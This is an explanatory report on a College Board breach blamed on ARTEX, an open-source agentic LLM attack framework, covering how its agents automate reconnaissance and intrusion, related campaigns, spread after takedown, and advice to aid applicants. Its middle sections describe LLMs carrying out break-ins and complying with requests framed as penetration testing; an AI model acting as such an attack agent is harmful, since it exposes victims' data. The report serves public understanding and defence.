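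Reed Smith also points out that the institutions affected by the Canvas breach had no part in Instructure's security decisions and could not independently audit its systems. Families applying for aid are in an even weaker position. A college requires the CSS Profile, the College Board provides it, and a company whose name they do not know stores the information they submit. Carly could avoid that company only by giving up the college's own aid or applying elsewhere.

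The College Board has more control because it chooses its vendors and can decide how much data each one receives. According to the College Board Privacy Statement, it sends vendors personal information only as necessary for their work. It can also ask them for proof that they have deleted old applications. Colleges have some influence too. After the Canvas breach, Federal Student Aid (2026), a US Education Department office, advised institutions to review their data-sharing agreements and confirm that the companies connected to their systems met security requirements. For CSS Profile, that would mean asking the College Board which companies store applicants' information and for how long.

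## What is ARTEX, and what does it automate?

ARTEX, the tool the College Board suspects its attackers used, is a free, open-source program that uses a large language model (LLM) to plan and carry out intrusions. Its developer published it in summer 2026 as a penetration-testing tool, and criminals and state-linked groups were using it within weeks.

This kind of software is an agentic attack framework. "Agentic" means the LLM takes actions, such as running other programs, instead of only answering questions.

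### How an agentic attack framework works

Security testers and criminals have long had software for the separate steps of a break-in. One program might list an organisation's internet-connected computers, and another might check them for known weaknesses. But a person had to read the results and decide what to do next, which took time and skill. An agentic attack framework leaves most of those decisions to an LLM.

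ARTEX divides the work among several AI agents, according to *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a report by Cisco's security research group, Talos. A planner agent breaks the operator's objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. The framework records their findings in a shared graph, which works like a map of the target.

Suppose a museum hires a tester to find out whether a stranger could get at its members' home addresses. In outline, the test might go like this:

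1. The tester enters the museum's web address and the goal.
2. The LLM starts with reconnaissance, which means finding out what systems the museum has. It picks a suitable tool, and the framework runs it.
3. The tool produces a list of websites, including an old page for job applicants that nobody has updated in years.
4. The list goes back to the LLM, which picks the old page as the most promising and selects a tool to examine it.
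5. The first attempt fails. The LLM uses the error message to choose a different approach.
6. The loop continues until the framework reaches the addresses, runs out of options or the tester stops it.

The museum gets a report on what to fix. A criminal could run the same loop without permission and copy the addresses at the end.

ARTEX has no LLM of its own, so the operator connects it to one from an outside provider. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and several Chinese models among those that work with it. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints most of the FBI alert that describes this. On the attackers' installations that investigators examined, the most common choice was DeepSeek's Flash family, which is capable and fairly cheap. The FBI saw no sign of those models refusing requests that the operator presented as penetration testing. Refusing would be difficult for any model,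 because the same request can be legal or criminal depending on whether the target's owner has agreed to it.

Published accounts differ slightly on how much of a break-in these frameworks can handle alone. The FBI says ARTEX automates multiple phases, from reconnaissance to data theft. Cisco Talos reports seeing frameworks automate the whole chain of an attack, but it also describes two of the later steps, moving through a victim's network and picking out data to steal, as a likely next development. The early stages are probably more fully automated than the later ones. ARTEX also has no built-in software for controlling computers after a break-in, so operators who want it have to add it.

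### What people still do

People chose the targets and supervised the attacks in the campaigns documented so far, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Attackers also have to rent a server, install the framework and pay for an LLM or steal access to one. After a break-in, someone has to decide whether to sell the data, use it for fraud or demand a ransom.

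The operator does much less between those points. Someone attacking ten organisations by hand has to keep track of ten sets of results, but a framework can attack all ten in parallel while the operator checks in occasionally. Human supervision may therefore range from close control in one campaign to a glance at a screen every few hours in another.

### From release to removal

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The FBI and Cisco Talos date the release to July 2026, while Greig dates it to August. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* puts it in late July, which would explain the disagreement.

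The same developer had already written ScopeSentry, a widely used Chinese program that finds an organisation's systems and scans them for weaknesses. Researchers at Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, describe ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of that earlier work. This may help explain how one developer's project was useful so soon after its release.

The FBI says attackers were using ARTEX by August. Some left their own files open to anyone on the internet, an exposure Censys dates to mid-August. The security company CrowdStrike published its findings on those attackers on 7 October.

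The developer responded the next day. He said that malicious users had abused ARTEX, that he had built it for authorised testing and that he was not responsible for crimes committed with it. He took the code off GitHub and said he would no longer publish it.

By then ARTEX had been public for about ten weeks, and an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. Within seven weeks the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. The FBI estimates the original had received between 1,500 and 2,000 stars before its removal. Users had also made more than 6,900 forks (copies that they can change and republish) of the translation. Other versions have new names, and the FBI mentions a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

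### What did the takedown achieve?

Operators control ARTEX from a web page called a console, and the number of consoles on the internet is the best measure of the framework's spread. Researchers can search for consoles by their browser icon, which is the same in every version, even renamed ones.

The largest count comes from the security company Intezer, as The Hacker News reports in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) presents a smaller count, which Censys published on 5 November. According to Greig, the FBI's figure of more than 1,600 also comes from Censys. It may be a later update.

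| Count | Consoles | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, 5 November | 1,465 | Servers with a visible console |
| Censys, grouping identical servers | About 815 | Separate installations |
| FBI alert, 13 November | More than 1,600 | Visible consoles in early November |
| Intezer, 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 | All internet addresses where a console appeared at any point |
| Intezer, after the removal | 7,596 | The part of the 8,427 that first appeared after 8 October |
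| Intezer, final week | About 4,200 | Consoles online during that week |

The figure of 1,600 is a count at one time, while 8,427 includes every console that appeared in almost six months, even if it was online for only a day. The difference between them therefore does not show three weeks of growth. The figure of 4,200 is a fairer comparison with 1,600 and still suggests rapid growth, although Intezer and Censys may not find the same consoles.

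The takedown did not stop ARTEX from spreading. Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared per week in August, but 900 to 1,300 appeared per week after the takedown. It is less clear whether the takedown slowed the spread or sped it up.

ARTEX was already growing quickly before 8 October. Intezer's totals imply that 831 consoles appeared before the removal. At most about 50 of these appeared in August, so most of the other 780 or so must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October. That is roughly 140 a week, many times the August rate.

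The removal also coincided with a lot of publicity. News of the attacks on South Korean banks broke on 30 September, and CrowdStrike's report and the English translation followed within about a week. Any of these could have attracted new users. Even more people might have installed ARTEX if the original had stayed online, but the translation alone gave them an easy substitute.

The takedown ended the developer's own updates to the public version. Without maintenance, the software could eventually stop working well, but so far other people appear willing to do that work. The security company ReversingLabs has examined 184 builds from 11 forks, according to The Hacker News.

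### Why a console is not an attacker

Many consoles belong to security researchers and penetration testers, and others probably belong to people who installed ARTEX out of curiosity. The median console in Intezer's data was reachable for eight days, but 1,458 were reachable for at least 30 days.

Counting can also overstate the number of installations. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to another server appears twice. About 650 of the servers that Censys found belonged to two groups with identical setups, so Censys estimated only about 815 separate installations.

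The counts also exclude consoles hidden from the public internet. ARTEX still works when its console is hidden, and a careful criminal has good reason to hide it. The visible consoles may therefore overrepresent beginners relative to the most capable attackers.

Censys looked for other signs of hostile use and found that 155 of the 1,465 servers it identified, about one in ten, were also running at least one tool common in cyberattacks. Those 155 may not all belong to criminals, since professional testers use many of the same tools. About 80 per cent of the consoles with a readable title were in Chinese and 19 per cent in English, but this shows only which version someone installed, not where the operators are.

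A count of consoles also cannot give the number of victims, because one operator can attack hundreds of organisations and another may attack none.

### The FBI alert of 13 November

The FBI issued its first public warning about ARTEX on 13 November 2026. The FBI said that various attackers had used the tool since at least August against organisations around the world, including in finance, government, healthcare and energy. It also said that attackers had gained privileged access in under three hours in some intrusions, and that people with little technical skill could use ARTEX to attack several targets at once. These two claims received most of the attention.

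The three-hour figure probably comes from Microsoft, which reported it for several attacks by a Chinese state-aligned group. It measures the time from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access, which means administrator-level control. An intruder with that access can usually open other people's data and change security settings. The figure is good evidence that those attacks were fast, but not that a beginner could do the same, because a state-aligned group presumably has experienced staff.

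The FBI's claim about skill is plausible, since the LLM makes decisions that once required training. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, made much the same point after the bank attacks. But the best-known campaigns are poor evidence for or against the claim, because security companies have linked them to state-aligned groups and to a criminal operation whose members' skills are unknown.

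According to the alert, the systems that ARTEX is good at finding are often secondary ones that get less attention from security staff, such as supplier portals, employee apps and half-forgotten old services. Agents can also map the connections between organisations, so an attacker may get into a large company through a weaker supplier.

ARTEX is fast but noisy. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes break-ins with more than 270 commands in an hour, about one every 13 seconds. That much activity may well set off alarms, but the FBI warns that defenders have little time to respond before the attack is over.

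The alert drew public attention a few days late, when the FBI's Dallas office shared it on X and more than five million people viewed the post (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*). The US was then having a series of unrelated technical failures at banks, airports and Microsoft, and some people suspected a connection. *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (ABC News, 2026) reports that an FBI official said ARTEX did not appear to be involved.

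### The announcement of 5 December

The FBI broadened its warning on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It called ARTEX one example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks and reported campaigns against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It also gave organisations more advice on detecting and resisting such attacks.

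The FBI currently uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because of an executive order from the Trump administration, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The term does not mean that the attackers' AI is smarter than people.

The FBI's announcement did not name victims, identify the attackers, report any arrests or say how many incidents there were. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had said that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. It did not say how many were successful break-ins. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

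CISA judges that the frameworks change the pace of attacks much more than the methods. Attackers still use familiar tactics against familiar weaknesses, but they work faster and target more organisations at once.

### South Korean financial institutions

The best-documented criminal use of ARTEX is in the attacks on South Korean banks and other financial firms, which became public on 30 September 2026. The first reports covered seven firms and more than 67,000 people, according to Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*. The FBI later used a figure of about 67,000.

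Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). That leaves roughly 42,000 people at other firms. The information exposed at Shinhan included customers' names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits.

By 14 October, the count had risen to 16 firms hit by suspected AI-driven attacks and about 100,000 personal records exposed, according to South Korea's financial regulator (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The two totals are not quite comparable, because one person can have several records. The regulator also found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it had reviewed, nearly a quarter, so the attackers did not necessarily need a very advanced tool.

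According to TechRadar's summary of CrowdStrike's account, the attackers broke into a service that loan brokers used for enquiries at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another. Both systems fit the FBI's description of secondary systems that receive less attention.

The evidence that the attackers used ARTEX is unusually strong because they left folders on their own servers open to the public. CrowdStrike found their instructions to the AI, records of past sessions and ARTEX settings there. The attackers mainly used a DeepSeek model, but also ran Grok and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. CrowdStrike believes the attackers were Chinese and wanted money, but nobody has publicly identified a person or group.

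### ConnectWise Cloud Backup

ConnectWise sells software that companies use to manage their computer systems, including a data backup service. On 21 October Microsoft said that a group it tracks as Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX to attack ConnectWise and its customers. This kind of attack, which reaches many organisations through a shared supplier, is called a supply chain attack.

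The group's AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. A tenant is one organisation's own area within a cloud service, so there is roughly one per customer. At peak, the agents made 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. The attackers also took over identities that ConnectWise's software used to connect to customers' systems, which let them into some of those systems.

Some reports make the attack sound much larger. Citing the FBI alert, gHale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, and Stanton wrote on 17 November that the attack had enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants. In the version that JC Post printed two days later, the FBI refers only to "attempted sign-ins". This matches Microsoft's account, so the FBI probably corrected its wording. How many customers' systems the attackers entered is not public.

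### Many targets, few break-ins

Other campaigns also show a large gap between targets and victims. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-based group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial LLM. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malicious software at nine of them.

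An earlier campaign using a different framework, Hermes Agent, had an even lower success rate. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used the framework against 460 targets, largely without human help, and obtained login data from three compromised systems.

A low success rate is not very reassuring when each attempt takes little effort. In an invented example, a skilled team can attack five organisations a month by hand and gets into one. An operator whose framework succeeds only 1 per cent of the time gets into five by attacking 500 in the same month.

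Attackers can also make other people pay for the AI. Greig reports that Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal the keys that customers use to access commercial LLMs. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys.

### Should developers publish such tools?

Publishing ARTEX benefits defenders, who can run it against their own systems and fix what it finds. The developer said he intended this use. The FBI also recommends automated testing in its December announcement, arguing that occasional tests by people show only how well an organisation resists attacks at human speed.

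Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents can do this work well. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a university network of about 8,000 computers. Their agent ARTEMIS, which is unrelated to ARTEX, did better than nine of the ten professionals. Such software might be affordable for small colleges that could never hire a team of professionals.

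Open code also makes attacks easier to study. Researchers can examine ARTEX's code and learn to recognise the tool, and Intezer could count its copies because they share an icon. A tool that criminals shared privately would be harder to track.

But attackers can use a new tool the day it appears, while defenders often need more time. An organisation has to hear about the tool, find someone to run it, and then repair the weaknesses it finds, which can mean replacing old software that staff still depend on. The organisations with the fewest security staff are likely to benefit last, although they may be among the easiest targets.

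A developer also cannot take back a release that turns out badly. Lake calls ARTEX "agentic asbestos", presumably because builders used asbestos widely before people understood how hard it would be to remove. ARTEX was public for about ten weeks, long enough for copies to outlast the original.

Keeping a tool private does not fully prevent misuse. TechRadar compares ARTEX with Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for penetration testers that criminals adopted widely, often through pirated copies. If the developer had never released ARTEX, some of its criminal users would probably have chosen another framework. CISA names four others, and Cisco Talos found more than 700 installations of one of them, PentAGI, on the internet.

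A more cautious developer could have given ARTEX to known testing firms and large software companies first. Someone would probably have leaked it eventually, but a few months' head start would have let defenders fix some of the weaknesses it finds most easily. This option ended when the developer released ARTEX in July, so his decision to publish it mattered much more than his decision to remove the code.

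ARTEX cannot do anything without a model, so even after the tool is released, LLM providers can watch for signs of an attack and close the accounts responsible. This works less well against someone using a stolen key, since the account belongs to an innocent customer, and it does not work at all against someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

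## How strong is the evidence that the attackers used AI?

The public evidence that the attackers used AI is thin. It consists of statements by the College Board, which has published no logs, files or technical findings to support them. AI use is still more likely than not, because the College Board can examine records that outsiders cannot, and attacks with agentic frameworks were common at the time. It is less certain that the tool was ARTEX.

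### What the College Board has said

The College Board first mentioned AI on its website on 27 November and gave journalists more detail over the next three days. *High Schoolers Rejoice as the Company Responsible for SAT Tests Is Attacked* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the version a spokesperson gave the New York Times.

| Date | Source | What the College Board said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November | College Board website | "Preliminary assessment" that the activity "involved sophisticated AI tools" |
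| 28 November | BleepingComputer, summarised by ThreatRoundup | AI-powered tools found the flaw in the professional sign-up page |
| 28 November | Reuters | Preliminary findings suggest that the attackers used ARTEX |
| 29 November | Marx, for NPR | "has the markings of being facilitated by ARTEX" |
| 29 November | ABC News | "ARTEX or some other agentic AI attack framework" |
| 30 November | New York Times, quoted by Landymore | "ARTEX or similar agent AI attack framework" |
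| 30 November | Marcelo and Gecker, for the Associated Press | "an agentic AI attack framework like ARTEX" |
| 2 December | College Board website | Same sentence as on 27 November |

The College Board said on its website that it had "determined" that the attackers had access to the account-creation and CSS Profile systems, but it called its view on their use of AI a "preliminary assessment". It kept both phrases on 2 December, after five more days of investigation, and still did not name ARTEX on the site.

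The comments to journalists seem to shift from ARTEX itself to any similar tool. This probably does not reflect a change of mind, because Marx and ABC News published almost the same quotation on the same day, and Marx's may stop earlier in the sentence. The broader version is safer to rely on, and it commits the College Board only to a type of tool.

The spokesperson's word "markings" suggests that investigators noticed a resemblance to known attacks. If they had recovered a copy of ARTEX or one of the attackers' servers, the spokesperson could have used a stronger word. However, organisations are often deliberately vague during an investigation.

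The account given to BleepingComputer is firmer and concerns how the attackers found the flaw. ThreatRoundup's summary of it doesn't use the words "preliminary" or "markings". The College Board may have been more confident on this point, or ThreatRoundup may have left out a qualification.

Every entry in the table comes from the College Board, so the entries do not independently confirm one another. Otto wrote on 30 November that the FBI had not publicly confirmed a link between ARTEX and the attack, and it does not appear to have done so by 5 December. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the FBI's 5 December announcement named no victims. Greig asked the College Board about the nature of the attack and received no reply. No independent expert appears to have publicly examined the claim, and no forensic report is known.

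### How headlines made the claim firmer

The College Board published no new evidence between 29 November and 1 December, but headlines from those days presented AI use as anything from a possibility to a fact. ABC News wrote of a "possible AI cyberattack", while Marx's headline attributed to the College Board the claim that hackers "likely used AI". Greig's headline also attributed the claim to the College Board but left out that the assessment was preliminary. Arghire's headline, *SAT Administrator College Board Breached in AI-Assisted Attack* (2026), presented AI use as a fact, as did Landymore's, which referred to "AI-Powered Hackers".

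Landymore's article presents the attackers' use of AI as the College Board's belief more clearly than its headline does, but many people see only the headline.

Otto was the most cautious. His headline does not mention AI, and he wrote that AI tools "may have" been involved, which is slightly weaker than the College Board's wording. But his article's search engine description calls the activity "linked to autonomous AI tools".

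### Three claims that need different evidence

"The attackers used AI" could mean that AI found the flaw, that AI carried out the intrusion, or that the attackers used ARTEX in particular. A person might find the flaw by hand and tell an AI agent to exploit it. Or an LLM might find the flaw, and a person might write an ordinary program to exploit it. A framework other than ARTEX could also both find and exploit the flaw.

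The College Board has not published evidence for any of the three claims, so this section can only describe what such evidence would look like and what else might explain it.

### Did AI find the flaw?

The best evidence would be the attackers' own records of what they asked an LLM to do and how it responded. CrowdStrike found such records after the attacks on South Korean banks because the attackers had left their servers open.

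The College Board's logs could also help, if they include the requests that reached the sign-up page before the break-in. The FBI lists fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of an AI agent. Suppose the page rejects a request because a date is in the wrong format, and two seconds later the same visitor resends it with only the date corrected. If this happened hundreds of times with many different errors, an LLM was probably reading the error messages.

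Attackers can also find a flaw quickly without AI. Ordinary scanners send a website thousands of variations on a request and note any odd response. They are fast, but they usually work through a set list and do not adapt to the wording of each error. A skilled person with a few home-made programs can test many variations and adapt to the errors, though more slowly. The attackers may also have bought the information from another criminal, in which case the College Board's logs would show them using the flaw but not searching for it.

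An attacker may find a flaw without leaving a trace, because a web page sends part of its code to every visitor's browser, and the attacker can have an LLM study that code on his own computer. The claim that AI found the flaw is therefore probably the hardest of the three to prove from the College Board's logs, although BleepingComputer's report stated it more firmly than the other two.

### Did AI carry out the intrusion?

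An intrusion usually leaves more evidence because the attacker has to interact with the victim's systems. Attackers who use agentic frameworks give up stealth for speed, according to *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026). Sudden bursts of activity in the logs would therefore be one clue that the attackers used AI.

Speed alone is weak evidence, because a simple program can start thousands of password resets without any AI. A fast sequence of different tasks would be stronger evidence. For example, an intruder might find a login in one system, try it in another within seconds and change approach when it fails. The FBI also mentions the use of newly discovered logins as a sign of AI agents.

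The password resets alerted account owners on Thanksgiving, which fits a fast, noisy tool. It would also fit a person who was careless, or who was rushing because they expected the College Board to fix the flaw soon.

Even complete logs might not settle whether the attackers used AI, because attackers can use it for only part of an attack. If an LLM wrote a program and a person ran it, the College Board's logs would probably look the same as if the person had written the program. People would also disagree about whether to call that an AI attack.

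### Was the tool ARTEX?

In its announcement of 5 December, the FBI described how to tell ARTEX from other AI tools. The word "artex" may appear in file names or in the user agent, a short label that a program sends to identify itself to a website. ARTEX may also create several account names within seconds, which would be relevant to an attack on a sign-up page. Rapid requests to several systems are less useful for identifying ARTEX because other frameworks make them too.

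The FBI published this guidance a week after the College Board first named ARTEX. The FBI may have shared some of it privately before then, or the College Board's investigators may have had their own way of recognising the tool.

A user agent is easy to fake because the sender chooses what it contains. The FBI warns that attackers may change theirs, or include words such as "authorized" to look harmless. The attackers could therefore have used ARTEX even if the word "artex" does not appear in the logs. Finding the word would not prove that ARTEX was responsible for the breach, because thousands of ARTEX consoles were online in late November and one of their operators could have scanned the College Board's website without getting in. Investigators would need to connect the ARTEX requests to the activity that started the password resets.

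The FBI's announcement lists about 100 internet addresses associated with malicious activity, which could provide more evidence. If the College Board has the full address behind the North Bergen location, it can check whether that address is on the list. But hosting companies reassign addresses, so an address an attacker used in October may belong to an innocent customer in November. The FBI recommends looking for other evidence before acting on a match.

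The strongest evidence would be a recovered ARTEX console containing the College Board's web address, the operator's instructions and the results, but nobody has publicly reported finding one. If its records were complete enough, such a console could support all three claims.

Proof that the tool was ARTEX would still say little about who used it, because anyone can download it.

### How much should the "markings" count?

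The "markings" are weaker evidence of AI use if they also appear often in attacks without AI.

Imagine 1,000 intrusions like the one at the College Board. Suppose that 30 per cent of them, or 300, use an agentic attack framework, and that the markings appear in 90 per cent of those, or 270. The other 700 do not use a framework. If the markings also appear in 30 per cent of those, that adds 210 intrusions, for a total of 480 with markings. An investigator who sees the markings is then looking at one of those 480 cases, of which 270 involve a framework:

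270 ÷ (270 + 210) ≈ 56 per cent

The markings have raised the chance of AI use from 30 per cent to 56 per cent, which is only slightly better than even. If they appear in just 5 per cent of the other intrusions, there are 35 false matches instead of 210:

270 ÷ (270 + 35) ≈ 89 per cent

Signs such as a burst of fast requests are probably weak evidence of AI use, since ordinary automated attacks produce them too. An ARTEX label from a known attacker's server, tied to the password resets, would be stronger evidence.

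The result also depends on the starting figure, so the table repeats the calculation assuming that only 10 per cent of such intrusions use a framework.

| How often the markings appear without a framework | Chance of AI use if 30% of intrusions use a framework | Chance of AI use if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 25% |
| 5% | 89% | 67% |

The calculation should start from the actual share of similar intrusions that involve an agentic offensive framework, but nobody has published that figure. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) reports "numerous incidents" but gives no number. A CISA spokesperson also declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies such breaches had affected (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). Even a count would not be enough to give the share.

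The attackers must be less likely to have used ARTEX in particular than to have used some agentic framework. Suppose that ARTEX is used in half of all intrusions that involve a framework, and that the markings are equally common with every framework. The 56 per cent chance of AI use then becomes a 28 per cent chance of ARTEX, and the 89 per cent chance becomes about 44 per cent. Evidence specific to ARTEX would raise these figures, but the College Board has not said whether it has any.

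### Reasons to believe the College Board

The timing is consistent with the attackers having used ARTEX. The FBI issued its first public alert about the tool on 13 November, less than two weeks before Thanksgiving. At the time, about 1,100 new ARTEX consoles were appearing each week. An attacker looking for a free tool that month could easily have chosen ARTEX.

The College Board also resembles the kind of target that ARTEX suits. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) particularly encourages organisations with self-service portals and supplier systems to protect themselves. A sign-up page is a self-service portal, and the College Board suspects that the breach at its vendor is linked to its own.

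Some of the methods in the FBI's alert also match. Attackers using ARTEX have taken over accounts through password resets, which probably happened to some College Board users. They have also created new administrator accounts. This would be a natural thing to try on a badly protected sign-up page, but the College Board has not reported that anyone did.

The College Board has the best access to the evidence, and it named a tool, ARTEX, that others can check for. Inventing the link would be risky because it has notified federal law enforcement. Blaming ARTEX also does little to excuse the breach, since the tool is free and the FBI says that people with minimal technical expertise can use it.

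### Reasons for caution

A breached organisation can benefit from calling the attackers' tools "sophisticated", because the word makes the breach seem harder to prevent. That may matter to angry parents and later to regulators or courts. The College Board also compared itself with "other major institutions worldwide", which makes its security look less unusual. Its assessment may still be right, but these incentives are a reason to want evidence from someone else.

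Even if the attackers used AI, the flaw may have been easy to find and exploit. CISA says agentic frameworks target the same vulnerabilities as other attackers, and the FBI says they combine several minor configuration mistakes. The College Board would still be responsible for a basic error in a sign-up page if an AI agent found it first.

The match with the FBI's November alert is also weak evidence of AI use, because a large share of ordinary intrusions would match something in the alert. It lists many common ways of breaking into a website, including weak passwords, stolen logins and pages that fail to check who is making a request. Education is not among the ten sectors the FBI names as targets, but this matters little because the FBI gives them as examples.

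The alert could also have influenced the investigation. Millions of people saw the FBI's post about ARTEX in mid-November, so it was an obvious tool to suspect when something strange happened at the end of the month. Ritsch mentioned ARTEX to Reuters only two days after users began complaining, which gave investigators little time to rule out other tools.

Early claims about ARTEX have needed correction before. In the ConnectWise case, the FBI first reported access to customers' systems, but mentioned only attempted sign-ins in the later version of its alert in the Salina Post.

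### The November outages

People had already blamed ARTEX for events that it probably did not cause. A series of failures began on Thursday 12 November with a widespread Microsoft 365 outage. On Friday, the day the FBI published its alert, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for hours. Several large banks had problems the following Monday, and on Tuesday the National Security Agency confirmed that a disruption had affected some of its internal systems during scheduled maintenance.

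By Tuesday evening, officials had not linked any of these failures to ARTEX or said they were cyberattacks, according to Stanton. The FAA's problem came from faulty networking equipment, and Microsoft blamed a technical issue. The causes of some other failures were still unclear. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said it was too early to know whether there had been any malicious activity.

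Skinner reported on 5 December that officials had attributed most of the disruptions to technical problems, although the Agriculture Department had reported a cybersecurity incident. Real attacks also took place in those few days. On the Monday of the bank problems, hackers exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service companies use to improve their websites, and inserted malicious code into the sites of at least 178 organisations. The timing of an event was therefore weak evidence that it was an attack, and even weaker evidence of which tool the attackers used.

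The College Board has better grounds for claiming that the attackers used AI than people had for blaming ARTEX for the grounded flights. An intrusion certainly took place, and the College Board's investigators have presumably studied the logs. But anyone who believes the claim mainly because ARTEX was in the news is reasoning the same way as the people who blamed ARTEX for the flights.

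## What did the shutdown mean for applicants, and what are they owed?

The shutdown kept students from submitting the CSS Profile in the last four days before 1 December, when many colleges' early applications were due. Whether a student lost anything depended mainly on the college, which sets its own aid deadline and decides what to accept instead of the form. State laws may entitle some families to a formal notice and free credit monitoring if the attackers took their data, but those laws do not require anyone to extend an aid deadline.

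### Why the timing hurt

CSS Profile opens on 1 October each year, and colleges' deadlines for it often match their admissions deadlines, according to WTOP. The form had been open for about eight weeks when the College Board took it offline on 27 November, and families who had already submitted it did not need it again. But the shutdown probably caught many others partway through, because Thanksgiving weekend is a natural time to finish a long financial form, with parents at home and the deadline close.

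More than 230 colleges require the CSS Profile, Alonso reports, and 1 December was an early-decision deadline for many of them. In early decision, a student applies to their first-choice college before any others and promises to attend if admitted. A student can usually withdraw if the aid is too low, but cannot judge that without an aid offer.

The problem would grow if the outage continued, since Inquisitr puts the end of the application season at about 1 January. Brendan Williams of uAspire, a Boston nonprofit that helps students get to college, told Alonso he hoped the form would return before the holiday break, when students lose the help of school counsellors for a while. Losing that help matters most to students whose parents have never filled in such a form.

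People without a College Board account were worse off because they could not start. They could include divorced parents who needed a separate account to complete their part of a child's application. By 5 December the College Board had apparently not announced the return of either CSS Profile or new sign-ups.

### How colleges responded

The College Board could not move the deadlines itself. It said it was contacting every institution that uses CSS Profile and "encouraging them to provide applicants with flexibility".

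There is little public evidence of what the colleges did. Farrington (2026), in *College Board Takes CSS Profile Offline After Hack*, checked eight colleges with deadlines on 1 or 2 December and found that none had posted an extension. He published this on the Sunday of a holiday weekend, less than two days after the College Board's first statement, so it is weak evidence of what the colleges decided once their offices reopened. On 2 December Alonso wrote that several colleges had still not updated their websites, but she cited Farrington and may not have checked again. She reported that some colleges had told news outlets they were in touch with affected applicants and planned to be flexible.

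Grinnell College in Iowa gave her the most detail, although it had no 1 December deadline. It was writing to each affected applicant to explain how to send documents securely and to assure them that the outage would not affect their eligibility for aid. It had not yet decided whether to change any deadlines.

Contacting applicants individually works well for those the college knows about, but a student who had not yet sent anything might not be on the list, and might assume the deadline had passed and give up. A notice on the aid office's website would reach that student too and would cost the college very little.

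The simplest way for a college to be flexible was to accept the CSS Profile late. But colleges often announce early-decision results in mid-December, so a long extension could mean admitting students before working out their aid. A college could also collect the information through its own form or ask for tax documents, which would keep its schedule but make families do the work twice. Or it could make a provisional offer based on the FAFSA, the federal aid form, and correct it later. That estimate could be inaccurate for a family with a valuable house, because the FAFSA does not count the family home and some colleges do.

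### A student with an unfinished form

Suppose Mateo, an invented classmate of Carly's, is applying early decision to a college that requires his application and CSS Profile by 1 December. He has filled in half the Profile and plans to finish it on Saturday 28 November, but when he tries to open it, it is unavailable.

Applicants should still submit their applications for admission on time. Colleges usually accept these through their own websites or a shared service such as the Common App, which the College Board does not run.

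He should also file the FAFSA if he hasn't already, as Farrington advises. It runs on the Education Department's systems, so the breach did not close it. uAspire's *Financial Aid Checklist* says that students and parents must each create a username and password before they start. Mateo's mother should create hers over the weekend rather than risk a problem with her account on Tuesday night. Shortly after he submits the form, he will get a summary with his Student Aid Index, a number colleges use to work out how much aid a student needs. He can offer that number to the college as a first estimate.

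The most important step is to write to the college's financial aid office before the deadline, and a short email is enough. He should give his name and applicant number, explain that he had started the CSS Profile but could not submit it because of the outage, and ask for a new date. He should also ask whether the office will accept something else in the meantime, since uAspire notes that some colleges have their own aid forms. If he phones, he should ask for the answer by email too, so that he has a written record. A screenshot of the College Board's outage message would also help.

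If the college asks for tax returns, Mateo should upload them through its applicant website rather than send them by ordinary email, which can leave copies in both mailboxes for years.

The College Board is less likely to be able to help with the deadline. According to its *Contact Us* page, it has separate phone lines for CSS Profile and IDOC, its document service, and callers must give their security phrase to prove who they are, so Mateo will want to find his before he calls. The College Board has not said publicly whether half-finished forms are safe, but staff may be able to tell him about his.

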